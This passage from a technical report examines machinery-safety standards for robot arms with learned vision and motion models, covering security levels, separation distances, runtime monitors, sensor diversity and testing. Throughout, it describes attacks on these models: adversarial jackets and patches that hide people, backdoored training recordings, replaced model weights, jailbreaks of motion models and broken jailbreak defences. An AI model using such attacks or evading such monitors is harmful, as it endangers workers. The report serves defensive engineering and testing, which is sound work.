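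SRSL1 protects the isolated cell less than it seems to. The arm has to check its stored software at start-up, but a simple checksum is enough. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who replaces the camera model can usually calculate a new one. SRSL1 also does not require the arm to verify where new software came from. If malware on the technician's laptop altered the model before the visit, the arm would accept the file because the technician would have the right password and authorisation. The Triton attackers also reached their target through an engineering workstation. Since a manufacturer may always choose a higher level than the minimum, it makes sense to sign the model's weights even for an isolated arm.

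The motion model doesn't appear in the table because the draft assigns levels only to safety functions. CENELEC requires manufacturers to protect every accessible interface that can affect safety, and it defines "critical data" as data whose manipulation can increase a hazard. The motion model's weights fit that definition. But the graded measures apply to safety functions and their interfaces, so a manufacturer could give the camera model full SRSL3 protection and the motion model very little.

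### Using IEC 62443 instead

The procedure with SRSLs is the draft's Approach A. Approach B relies on IEC 62443, a series of international standards on the security of industrial control systems. Manufacturers may use either approach. Both start from the ISO 12100 risk assessment and include a threat assessment.

Approach B draws on three parts of the IEC 62443 series. One covers how a company develops its products, from threat modelling to handling reported vulnerabilities. The other two contain technical requirements, one for whole systems and the other for components such as controllers. The series grades these requirements in security levels from 1 to 4, where level 2 means resistance to deliberate attacks by people with simple means and ordinary skills.

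For a machine's safety functions, the draft selects requirements mostly at level 2, with level 1 for separating networks and for access to logs. The selection is the same for every machine, so the isolated arm and the remotely serviced arm would have to meet the same requirements. Approach A adjusts its requirements to the threat, so it requires less for the isolated arm. Which approach is stricter for the remotely serviced arm is less clear. Approach B includes protection against floods of traffic that overload the controller, which Approach A doesn't list, but Approach A may require stronger cryptography.

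Approach A suits a company that builds a few types of machine from bought-in controllers and has no security department. The company can use its existing risk assessment to work through the safety functions one by one. Approach B suits a large robot manufacturer that already develops its controllers under IEC 62443, particularly if it sells them to other machine builders who want evidence that the controllers are secure. Such a manufacturer may also save work on the Cyber Resilience Act, because CENELEC's draft amendment *Security for industrial automation and control systems* maps the component requirements to that Act.

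A machine builder can also compensate for a weaker component elsewhere in the system, for example by putting a controller with poor access control behind a firewall. The component's instructions must then state which requirements it doesn't meet. This helps a builder who buys a camera system containing a trained model, but only for the properties that IEC 62443 covers.

Neither approach protects the model's secrecy. Approach B lists "none" under data confidentiality, and Approach A has no measure for it. This omission fits a standard about tampering, though stolen weights make later attacks easier.

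### Three statements that learned components put under strain

Three general statements in the December 2025 draft make its method manageable. They are reasonable for a press or a conveyor, where the program fixes what the machine can do, but each is harder to defend for a machine with a learned component.

#### "Vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards"

The threat assessment comes second because CENELEC's draft assumes that the manufacturer has already found every hazard. On that assumption, an attacker can only weaken the protection against hazards already on the list. This is nearly always true for a press, because its tool only moves up and down and no change to the software will make it move sideways.

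A motion model can produce movements that nobody planned. Suppose the manufacturer assessed the arm for packing light cardboard boxes, and someone has left a knife for opening deliveries on the bench. An attacker who steers the motion model could make the arm pick up the knife. This is plausible because a backdoor has already made a laboratory arm move the wrong object. The manufacturer also chose the stopping distance for an empty gripper, and a 20-centimetre blade would reach 20 centimetres further.

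ISO 12100 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. By that definition the attack created no new hazard, because the moving arm and the knife were both there before it. It only created a new hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to them. A defender of the statement could point to this distinction, but it doesn't help much, because the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to prevent hazardous situations.

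The statement can hold if the manufacturer bases the list of hazards on everything the arm can physically do, rather than on the movements it should make. The list would then cover the arm's whole reach at full speed, with any nearby object it could grip or throw. This assessment is longer and more pessimistic, but no attack on the motion model can make the arm do anything it doesn't cover. A manufacturer that lists only the planned movements should review the hazards again after the threat assessment.

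#### The probability of an attack "cannot be predicted"

Under the draft, the assessment must therefore ignore how likely the machine is to be a target. The DGUV checklist contains the same rule. This seems the soundest of the three statements, because nobody has statistics on attacks against person detectors, and without the rule a manufacturer could always argue that a packing arm is an unlikely target. The rule is arguably stricter than section 1.2.1 of the Regulation, which covers only "reasonably foreseeable" attempts.

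What remains is the likelihood that an attack succeeds once someone tries it. The distinction is easier to see when the risk is written out:

chance of injury = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × chance that a person is then hurt

The draft leaves out the first factor and asks for a judgement on the second, so the result is not a rate per hour. A manufacturer therefore can't combine an SRSL with a performance level or use a high score on one to make up for a low score on the other.

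A laboratory can measure the second factor to some extent for a learned component, as researchers did with adversarial clothing and backdoors. The success rates depend heavily on the set-up, but they are better evidence than a general rating of the attacker's skill. The draft doesn't use such success rates in its three factors.

Ratings of attacker capability also go out of date quickly as attack tools spread. The manufacturer should date each rating and redo it when new attacks appear.

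#### External systems are "out of the scope"

The draft covers the machine's interfaces to outside systems but not the systems themselves. This is practical because a machine builder can't secure a customer's whole factory network. But large motion models need powerful processors, which gives manufacturers a reason to run them on a remote server. A robot arm then sends its camera images to the server and receives movement commands in return.

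Under the draft, the manufacturer would secure the connection, and at SRSL3 the arm would reject altered or replayed messages. However, if an attacker replaces the model on the server, the server sends commands for harmful movements in correctly protected messages. The arm accepts them because the measures confirm who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the right model produced it.

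With the motion model in the cloud, the camera model on the arm can still stop the arm when someone comes near. If the manufacturer also moves the camera model to the cloud, the safety function runs on a system that the standard doesn't cover.

This reading of the exclusion is open to two objections. First, CENELEC also requires that connections not allow hazardous situations, and it names cloud services as an example of a connection. An arm that can hit someone because of a wrong answer from a server seems to break that rule, however secure the link is. Second, it is doubtful that a server performing a safety function is "external", since the machine's control system would be incomplete without it. The Cyber Resilience Act, for its own purposes, similarly treats remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to perform one of its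 functions.

The argument doesn't need to be settled for most machines, because an arm that depends on a distant server to detect people is poorly designed. Losing the connection would either stop the work or remove the protection. The exclusion is a more practical problem for update servers, which nearly every connected machine relies on. A manufacturer could meet all of the draft's requirements for the arm and still keep its signing key on a badly protected server.

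#### Whether the final draft keeps them

The national bodies voted on a revised text, so these statements may have changed. The best public evidence is an October 2026 account by IBF Solutions, which still describes the method as adding a threat analysis to the risk assessment "without introducing new hazards". This evidence is weak because the account takes its details from the 2025 draft. A manufacturer should check the published wording before relying on any of the three statements.

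### Adversarial inputs and training data

The requirements in the December 2025 draft mention neither adversarial inputs nor training data, and the draft's definitions fit adversarial inputs poorly. CENELEC defines corruption as an "accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data", but a jacket printed with an adversarial pattern modifies no data. The draft also does not count ordinary events during operation, such as someone opening a safety gate, as interventions. A person walking into the camera's view is much more like someone opening a gate than like a software change.

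The measures wouldn't help much even if the definition were wider. The image of the jacket has the right format, size and range of values, so it would pass the checks on incoming data at SRSL1 and SRSL2. At SRSL3, data must also make sense in context. This requirement appears among rules on syntax and protocols and probably wasn't written with pictures of people in mind, though an optimistic assessor might read it as requiring a comparison with a second sensor.

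The method is therefore most misleading for a completely isolated arm. The arm's camera-based stop gets SRSL0, which adds no requirements, although the jacket works as well on it as on an internet-connected arm. If a manufacturer rated the jacket on the three factors anyway, exposure would be high for anyone who can walk up to the bench, the window would last the whole shift, and the necessary skill would be falling as researchers publish their methods. These ratings are again illustrative, but they would make the attack potential at least moderate in both settings.

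The draft more plausibly covers training data. It applies to development as well as operation, and manipulated recordings can increase a hazard, so they arguably meet its definition of critical data. But its specific measures for software check only integrity and origin, which doesn't reveal a backdoor. Approach B offers slightly more, because the IEC 62443 rules on development require a company to manage the security risks of components from outside suppliers. Those components would include a ready-made base model, and a manufacturer could reasonably extend the same process to recordings from a contractor.

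The German checklist has 66 items, some of which involve hands-on tests, such as trying to manipulate the logs. None concerns training data or misleading sensor inputs, so a robot arm could pass all 66 without anyone having tested whether its vision model can be fooled.

This could also become a legal problem. The draft is supposed to cover point (a) of section 1.2.1, on malicious attempts. If CENELEC publishes the standard as covering that point in full, a manufacturer could argue that following it creates a presumption of conformity for attacks through the sensors too. An authority would answer that a standard about modified data can't support a presumption about unmodified data. The authority has the better argument, but CENELEC could avoid the dispute by adding one sentence to the standard's annex on its relationship to the Regulation.

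### What other standards add

The technical specification IEC TS 63074 (2023) already gives guidance on security threats to safety-related control systems, and CENELEC approved a European version in January 2024. It covers countermeasures such as multi-factor authentication, network design, and controls on portable devices, wireless links and remote access. It also covers which events should prompt a new risk assessment, and what information the device supplier, machine manufacturer, integrator and user should share with one another. The guidance on sharing information is useful for a learned component, since the company that trained the model often isn't the one that sells the machine.

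The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, adds cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as security affects the robot's safety. Part 1 applies to robot manufacturers and Part 2 to the companies that install robots, so both have to consider how security affects the packing arm's safety.

National bodies have also produced guidance. In Italy, UNI (2026) published a practice document with its own procedure for machine builders, in which they analyse the product's interactions, estimate the cyber risks and then choose measures to reduce them.

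## Designing the machine to stay safe when a learned component is compromised

If an attack stops the packing arm's camera model from detecting a worker, the worker's safety depends on how fast the arm is moving and what else can stop it. From strongest to weakest, the manufacturer's four basic design options are to keep learned components out of the safety function, limit them with an independent runtime monitor, combine them with different sensors, or rely on them alone.

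The stronger designs usually cost speed or floor space. The calculation that sets how far an arm must stay from people shows how much.

### How far away the arm has to stop

An arm that stops for people must do so before they can reach it. The gap it needs is called the protective separation distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the formula from ISO/TS 15066 term by term:

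distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + arm's speed × reaction time + arm's stopping distance + allowances

The allowances cover how far a hand can reach before the sensor detects it, and errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Suppose someone walks towards the packing arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1.0. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to stop.

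| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| The arm moves before it starts braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The arm moves while braking | Measured | 0.15 |
| Allowances | Chosen by the designer | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.09 |

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 moved these formulas into its Annex L, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). The standard itself, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), labels that annex "normative", so a company can't claim to follow the standard without applying the annex.

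The result depends heavily on the assumed speed of the person. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the values in ISO 13855, the general standard on positioning safeguards, as 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching hand. At 2.0 metres per second, the packing arm needs a distance of 1.25 metres. The *Distributed Virtual Model Control* experiment assumed only 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. At that speed, the packing arm would need 0.77 metres. The current edition of ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery — Positioning of safeguards* (2024), excludes running, jumping and falling, so neither standard value covers someone running.

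Suppose an attack delays detection by half a second. The person and the arm keep approaching each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, so they would cover 1.3 metres in that time, which is more than the whole separation distance. They would meet after about 0.42 seconds, before the camera model detected the person. The arm would have to stay 2.39 metres away to allow for the delay, and no distance would be enough if a jacket hid its wearer from the model completely.

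Ordinary wear uses up the same margin. In a worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), slower reactions, weaker brakes and less certain sensing together add 0.956 metres to the required distance, and the brakes account for 0.70 of that. A manufacturer that calculates the distance for a new machine in good conditions leaves no margin for an attack.

#### What an independent laser scanner changes

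A safety laser scanner is a lidar that locates objects with conventional software. Mounted horizontally near the floor, it detects the worker's legs whatever pattern is on their jacket. If the scanner can stop the arm through its own safety controller, a half-second delay in the camera model no longer matters. If the scanner's reaction time is also 0.1 seconds, the arm still needs only 1.09 metres.

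The simplest scanner, however, watches a fixed field around everything the arm can reach, regardless of where the arm is. Motion and Mechatronics, a trade publication, gives the formula for the separation distance, S, in the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. K is the person's speed, and T is the total time from detection to standstill. DDS is how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts, and Z covers supplementary distances. The formula omits the arm's own movement because the distance is measured from the edge of its reach.

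With the same 0.2 metres for the last two terms, the field must extend 0.84 metres beyond the arm's reach. If the arm can reach 1.3 metres, nobody can enter a circle of about 14 square metres around it while it works. A camera that tracks people lets someone stand at one end of the bench while the arm packs at the other, which is much of the reason for using one.

Adding an outer warning field around the inner protective field can reduce the number of stops. In the robot cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a scanner watches both fields. The arm stops when someone enters the inner field, and its permitted speed rises steadily across the outer one, so it is limited to half speed when someone is halfway across. The researchers also record where people usually stand and use the records to propose better boundaries. This could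 recover some floor space, but the records then influence a safety setting, so the manufacturer should protect them as critical data.

### What each design protects against

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) discuss similar designs in technical report TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The table shows whether each design still protects a person at the bench if an attack on a learned component succeeds.

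| Design | Connection | Supply of data or models | Sensors | Instructions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned component in the safety function | Yes, unless the attacker also reaches the scanner or its settings | Yes | Yes against printed patterns, but not against attacks on the scanner | Yes | Floor space and more stops |
| Independent runtime monitor | Up to its limits, if it runs on separate hardware | Up to its limits | Up to its limits | Up to its limits | Speed |
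| Learned component combined with different sensors | Only if one channel stays out of reach | Only where another sensor covers the person | Only if one sensor that covers the person still works | Yes, if the detection channels take no instructions | Equipment and false stops |
| Learned component alone | No | No | No | Yes, if a separate model handles instructions | Little equipment, but much harder evidence |

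#### Keeping the learned component out

In the strongest design, the stop depends on the scanner alone. The camera model can still slow the arm early or help it plan around people, so that the scanner rarely has to stop it. If an attacker feeds the camera model misleading images or replaces the model, the arm works less smoothly and stops more often, but the scanner still stops it when necessary.

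An attacker can still target the scanner by changing its field settings or sending false laser returns. The scanner's software is much smaller than a neural network and its behaviour is fixed, so ordinary security measures suit it better. However, the scanner can't distinguish a worker from a trolley, so the arm has to stop for both.

#### Limiting it with a monitor

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler mechanism that stops the machine when it reaches a set limit. On the packing arm, it could use the joints' position sensors to check the arm's speed and location many times a second. These checks don't depend on why the motion model chose a movement. A jailbreak of the kind Perlo and colleagues describe may cause the model to accept a dangerous task, but it doesn't change the monitor's speed limit.

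At 1.0 metre per second, the arm travels 0.25 metres between crossing a limit and coming to rest, so the monitor must trigger at least that far before the edge of the permitted space. The monitor also needs hardware and settings that the motion model's computer can't change.

A lower speed limit makes the arm much safer. If the monitor limits the arm to 0.25 metres per second and its brakes are just as strong, the separation distance falls to about 0.51 metres. If the camera model misses someone, the arm hits them with a sixteenth of the energy. But long movements then take about four times as long, which may make the arm uneconomic. TR 5469 warns that overly simple limits can lead the learned component to simply imitate the limiter, which leaves little reason to have a learned component.

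Some researchers build the separation rule into the motion controller. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) predicts the smallest gap between person and robot over the whole stopping movement by checking the gap at the start, at the end of the reaction time and when the robot comes to rest. The controller then permits only movements that keep the gap large enough. This should be less disruptive than stopping at a fixed boundary. But the calculation needs the person's position. If an attack makes the camera system miss the person or report the wrong position, the controller can work as designed and still let the robot get too close.

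The usual argument for monitors has the same problem, because it works only for failures the monitor can observe. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), which concerns road vehicles, argues that an assessor can accept a complex model that fails without warning if a verifiable monitor detects the failure and brings the vehicle to a safe state. A monitor that reads only the arm's joints can detect excessive speed, but not that the learned component has missed a person.

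#### Combining different sensors

A scanner near the floor covers a thin slice of the room, so it may miss someone who stands outside its field and leans over the bench. A camera above the bench can detect that person. A manufacturer might therefore use the scanner to detect people walking up and the camera to detect people leaning over. If a printed pattern stops the camera from detecting people, the scanner still protects anyone who walks up, but not someone leaning over.

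How the controller combines the sensors' results matters as much as which sensors it uses. An attacker has to deceive both sensors if either one can stop the arm, but just one if both must agree before it stops. Letting either sensor stop the arm is safer but causes more false stops. If each sensor causes two false stops per shift, together they will cause about four.

Feeding both signals into one neural network may remove the benefit altogether, because an attacker can then target a single learned component. Researchers have already made clothing that evades detectors combining ordinary and thermal images.

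#### Relying on it alone

An arm that relies only on a camera and a learned detector needs the least equipment and can share space most freely. The manufacturer then has to show that the detector resists attack, which is difficult partly because defences may not last. TR 5469 lists methods for removing adversarial changes from images and notes that two of them, MagNet and Defense-GAN, later failed in some scenarios.

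ISO 13855 offers limited help. The vision devices it lists work by comparing the scene with a reference pattern or by stereo vision. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't explicitly include an ordinary camera with a trained person detector.

A camera alone might be acceptable for an arm so slow and light that it can't injure anyone. In that case the limits on speed and force, rather than the camera, protect people, so the manufacturer should treat those limits as the safety function.

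### How TR 5469 grades the use of AI

The older functional-safety standards, which set reliability requirements for safety functions, were not written for trained models, and some forbid AI. TR 5469 gives a method for deciding how far those standards can still be used. Its first step is to grade how the machine uses AI. The packing-arm examples are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
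|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | The camera model triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A model reports that the camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool helps write the stopping software |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | An AI tool helps develop a diagnostic display |
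| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The motion model often brings the arm close to people |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour | A model on an isolated computer counts finished boxes |

The report then sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology entirely under existing functional-safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as further testing. For Class III, nobody knows of methods that would be sufficient. According to TR 5469, deep-learning models will probably fall mostly into Classes II and III, though the software libraries that run them may be Class I.

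At level D, existing standards are enough for any class. At every other level, Class II technology needs additional requirements, and according to the report, no suitable set is known for Class III. The report also allows learning during use only at level D, so it does not allow a camera model that triggers the stop to keep learning at the customer's factory.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies level D to refuelling ships with hydrogen. Two models estimate a leak and forecast where the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A conventional controller shuts the system down when the measured hydrogen concentration is high enough to burn, whatever the models predict.

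The controller can use the same sensors as the models because a gas concentration is a single number it can compare with a limit. Flehmig and colleagues point out that a conventional controller might not handle images reliably. The packing arm therefore needs a scanner instead of a conventional program that reads the camera.

The motion model may belong at level C, even though running it on a separate computer seems to qualify it for level D. The report's example of level C is a technique that changes how often the safety system has to act, and an attacker could do this by making the arm swing repeatedly towards the bench. A manufacturer that claims level D should therefore show that the separation and the motion limits hold when the model behaves as badly as it can.

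#### The successor, TS 22440

TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, whose first part will include requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page from the German standards body DIN, that part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used in development. Companies are meant to apply it together with existing functional-safety standards.

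TS 22440 was still a draft at the last public update, so a manufacturer can't yet claim to conform to it. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the document as a committee draft in October.

BSI, the British standards body, says the new document includes "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Given that wording, the document may not include a test for printed patterns.

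### Signed models, secure start-up and separated networks

All four designs need protection against tampering, because a scanner gives little protection if an intruder can shrink its field. The manufacturer's signature on the camera model's weights should also cover the stopping distances and the version number. Without a signed version number, an attacker could install an old model that has a genuine signature and a known weakness.

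Secure start-up extends the signature check to the whole computer. A small program that nobody can rewrite holds the manufacturer's public key. When the arm powers up, that program checks the next piece of software before running it. Each piece then checks the next in the same way, and the last one checks the model and its settings. If any check fails, the arm stays still. These checks do not detect changes made in memory after start-up, so the machine needs further checks while it runs.

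Signing works best for a fixed model. In *ARC-2*, a proposal from a small company, Eide and Holt (2026) note that if a model keeps learning, its fingerprint changes by design. They suggest checking whether such a model has stayed within a range of changes approved in advance, but this is much harder to do for a neural network than comparing two fingerprints.

Separated networks limit how far an intruder can get. The scanner, its safety controller and the arm's brakes can share a network that neither the update connection nor the motion model's computer can write to. The motion model can send movement requests but has no command for changing a limit.

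Safety messages need cryptographic protection in addition to their traditional safeguards. PROFIsafe, a common industrial protocol, lets stop commands travel over ordinary networks, including wireless ones. Ding and colleagues explain that it numbers the messages, sets a time limit for their arrival and adds a checksum. If messages stop arriving, the machine goes to a safe state. This works well against interference and broken cables, but an attacker who can write to the network can calculate a correct checksum.

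None of these measures stops an adversarial input, because the software and the camera's messages are genuine and only the model's answer is wrong. According to TR 5469, IT-security standards such as IEC 62443 deal with inputs that break software, but following existing standards is not enough to protect against inputs that make a working model give the wrong answer.

These checks also miss poisoned training data. The report suggests removing parts of the network that clean data rarely activates, then briefly retraining on data that the company itself has protected. This may weaken a backdoor, but retraining on clean data removed only part of the effect in one of the robot experiments, so these steps don't justify leaving out the scanner.

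### Where the architecture can still fail

#### Two channels and one deceived sensor

A manufacturer might run two different detectors on the same camera image and stop the arm if either finds a person. This would catch a fault in one processor and may catch some detection mistakes. It is much weaker against a printed pattern, because patterns designed to fool one detector often fool another. TR 5469 reports that combining varied models doesn't always give enough protection.

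The same jacket can defeat two cameras, and the same laser can defeat two scanners. It helps designers to ask what an attacker would have to do to defeat both channels. If one object or one software update is enough, the arm effectively has only one channel against that attack.

#### Harm inside the permitted limits

A monitor can only enforce the limits someone has given it. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the two usual approaches. One keeps the robot far enough away to stop in time. The other permits contact but limits its energy, which gives a maximum speed:

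maximum speed = F ÷ √(k × m)

F is the greatest contact force allowed for a part of the body, and k is the stiffness of that part. The mass m combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part, with 1/m equal to the sum of their reciprocals. The formula does not include what the gripper is holding, so a robot arm with a knife could stay below the speed limit and still cause a serious cut.

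Falling and thrown objects are another gap, because ISO excludes them from its rules on separation distance. The speed limit does help here, because a part released horizontally at 1.0 metre per second from a bench 0.9 metres high lands less than half a metre away. A heavy part can still break someone's foot, so its gripper needs a mechanical lock or a conventional interlock that keeps it closed until something supports the load. Keeping knives off the bench also reduces the risk, and costs less than any monitor.

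#### False stops that lead staff to disable protection

Suppose the arm stops unnecessarily 40 times in an eight-hour shift and each restart takes 30 seconds. The factory loses 20 minutes, and someone will eventually look for a way to switch the scanner off. An attacker can exploit this without hiding anyone from the camera, for example by placing a picture of a person in its view. The attack causes only harmless stops until staff respond by disabling the protection.

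Designers therefore need to treat a high rate of false stops as a safety problem. The arm should record which sensor caused each stop, and if stops suddenly increase, someone should check for interference as well as dirt. Slowing the arm before it stops also helps, as in a cell with a warning field. If staff sometimes need to override a protective device, the design should allow this only at low speed and for a limited time. ISO has separate clauses on overriding and on muting, where a device is suspended automatically, for instance while a pallet passes.

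#### Walking robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a machine whose software can't be trusted. This usually works for a fixed arm with suitable brakes, though the arm may leave someone trapped against the bench. A walking robot falls over without power because it has to keep controlling its balance to stand still, so its safe state depends on working software.

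Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid to find where the usual methods stop working. The robot carried small cubes between two workstations in an area of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. A safety controller sent the stop command by radio. Established methods could assess everything up to that point, but not the robot's own computer or the balancing controller that carried out the command.

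For comparison, the paper cites a standard Siemens emergency stop in which two switches cut the power. The chance that those switches fail dangerously is about 1.45 in a billion per hour. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the humanoid's balancing controller.

The G1 took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop, and the team put its worst total response time at about 1.1 seconds. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in that time, compared with 0.64 metres in the packing arm's response time. The designer must add the robot's own movement to that distance. The delay depends partly on when the stop command arrives, because a robot with one foot in the air has to put it down before it can stand still.

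The team also cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how the robot would behave if an attacker had altered its balancing controller. An altered controller could ignore the stop command, and cutting the power would then topple the robot. An attacker might also be able to topple the robot without altering the controller, since Ding and colleagues warn that too abrupt a stop can cause a fall.

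A walking robot therefore relies on its own control software for the last step, however good the sensors around it are. If that software is a learned component, the robot has the weakest of the four designs. Adding a second learned model to predict whether the robot can still stop safely may reduce the risk, but the failure rate would still be missing.

IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable when still. BSI explains that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and that ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial settings. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill these gaps but was still a committee draft in mid-2026.

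Until there is a standard, distance and physical barriers are the most dependable protection. A gate can stay locked until the robot has docked or sat down, and the barrier should be strong enough to hold the robot if it falls. Keeping people away sacrifices much of a humanoid's appeal, since it is meant to work where people do. A manufacturer that needs a robot to share space with people can often use a wheeled base that stays upright without power, so that cutting the power is again a safety measure.

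## Testing a learned component against deliberate attack

If the packing arm's manufacturer relies on the camera model to protect someone leaning over the bench, it needs evidence that the model withstands attack. Ordinary acceptance tests don't provide that evidence, because an attacker looks for conditions the tests didn't cover.

The available methods answer different questions:

| Method | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
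|---|---|---|
| Long operation without failure | Failures are rare in ordinary use | Inputs that an attacker chooses |
| Attack trials by a skilled team | This team, with its time and access, couldn't cause harm | Better teams and later methods |
| Adaptive attacks | The defence withstood people who knew how it worked | Attacks nobody has thought of |
| Physical trials | How often the whole machine stops for a given pattern | Other patterns, angles and lighting |
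| Screening of data and models | No sign of known kinds of tampering | Triggers the search didn't cover |
| Formal verification | A property holds for every input in a defined set | Inputs outside the set |
| Certified robustness | No change below a given size alters the output for a given image | Larger changes and other images |

### Three million hours without a failure

Performance level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a manufacturer tries to demonstrate this for the camera-based stop by running the arm and waiting. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is:

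chance of no failure = e^(−rate × hours)

At a rate of exactly one dangerous failure per million hours, the chance of seeing none falls to 5% after about three million hours. A manufacturer that sees no failure in that time can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. Running day and night, one arm would need 342 years to reach that total, and a thousand arms would need about four months. A single dangerous failure would raise the required total to 4.7 million hours. Testing would arguably have to start again if the model were retrained.

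Engineers can avoid this wait with relays and valves by calculating the failure rate from the known failure rates of their parts. They can't do this for a trained model, because it has no parts with known failure rates.

Even three million hours without a failure would be no evidence of how the arm behaves when an attacker chooses the input, because the calculation assumes that future images resemble past ones. If nobody wore an adversarial jacket during the test, the test didn't measure the arm's response to one.

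Statistics are more useful for repeated trials of one attack. If the arm stops in all n trials, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. For a dummy in a particular jacket, 300 stops in 300 trials put that bound at about 1%. But an attacker can keep trying, and at a 1% failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 approaches is 63%.

The published robot experiments are much smaller. The humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested came to a stable standstill in all 12 trials, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. The knife attack in *ANNIE* worked in 4 of 10 trials, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Wang and colleagues ran each task 50 times with their printed patch, enough to show a large effect. On one task, the arm succeeded 12% of the time with the patch. Its true success rate could be as high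 as 24%, still far below the 72% it achieved without the patch.

### Attack trials by a skilled team

In an attack trial, or red-team test, skilled testers try to make the machine cause harm. The manufacturer first has to decide how much the testers know, how long they have and what counts as success. For the packing arm, success should mean that the arm touches a dummy, not just that the model misses a person in some images.

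A test's result can depend on which attack the tester chooses. In the simulated tasks in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the paper's own method caused failure in 86.0% of attempts with simulated patches, without access to the robot's model. An older method, TMA-NES, caused failure in only 42.3%, barely more than the 39.5% with a harmless patch. A tester who used only TMA-NES might have concluded that the model coped well with adversarial patches.

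Testers who don't have the manufacturer's model can develop an attack using a similar one. Liu and colleagues used a model called FastWAM to design the patch that carried over to other robot models. They adjusted the patch's colours to disturb 32 internal signals that FastWAM computes just before it chooses a movement. If a manufacturer gives testers its model's weights, they can develop the attack on that model directly, and the result will still be meaningful if an attacker later steals the model.

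#### Attacks designed against the defence

A defence can look strong simply because the testers used attacks that predate it. An adaptive attack is one the tester designs against the defence itself. Suppose the manufacturer adds a filter that rejects images with unusually strong contrast. Existing patterns may fail, but an adaptive tester penalises contrast when calculating a new pattern, looking for a duller one that still hides a person.

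Testing of this kind has overturned many published results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers tested 12 well-known defences that protect language models from jailbreaks and similar attacks. Using both human attackers and algorithms, they chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, and they broke all 12 fully or substantially. These results are directly relevant to a motion model that is supposed to refuse dangerous instructions. They are also a warning about detectors, because the researchers regard attacks on language models and attacks on detectors as instances of the same adversarial machine learning.

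A defence that fails against experts may still stop a casual attacker, so a manufacturer could reasonably keep it. But it is weak evidence of safety, because one expert can publish a pattern that defeats it, and anyone can print that pattern.

### Physical trials with the real sensor

Attacks designed on a computer often weaken in a real workspace. According to *When Robots Obey the Patch*, real scenes contain more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion than simulated ones. A physical trial with the arm's own camera includes these effects as well as the controller and the brakes, so it can measure how far from the dummy the arm stops.

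Such a trial covers only the arrangement that the testers set up. Wang and colleagues fixed their patch to a rigid support that roughly faced the camera, so their result doesn't show how well a creased or tilted patch would work. A thorough trial for the packing arm might use five jackets, eight directions of approach and three kinds of lighting, or 120 combinations. At 300 one-minute runs per combination, the trial would take 25 days of continuous testing. Manufacturers will probably look for the worst combinations in simulation and test only those with the dummy.

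The testers also need control runs with an ordinary jacket. Robot models fail fairly often without any attack, and comparing the two sets of runs shows how many failures the pattern caused. The control runs also confirm that the detector normally recognises the dummy as a person.

### Screening for poisoned data and backdoors

A manufacturer can look for tampering in the training recordings or in the finished model. Inspecting a sample of recordings works only if the attacker changed many of them. In the experiment with joint positions as the trigger, Guo and colleagues poisoned 10 of 100 recordings, so a random sample of 20 would include at least one poisoned recording about 90% of the time. In the blue-cup experiment, only 2 of 202 recordings were poisoned, and a random sample of 20 would miss both about 81% of the time. An inspector would have to watch 157 recordings to have a 95% chance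 of seeing a poisoned one, and would still have to notice that something was wrong with it.

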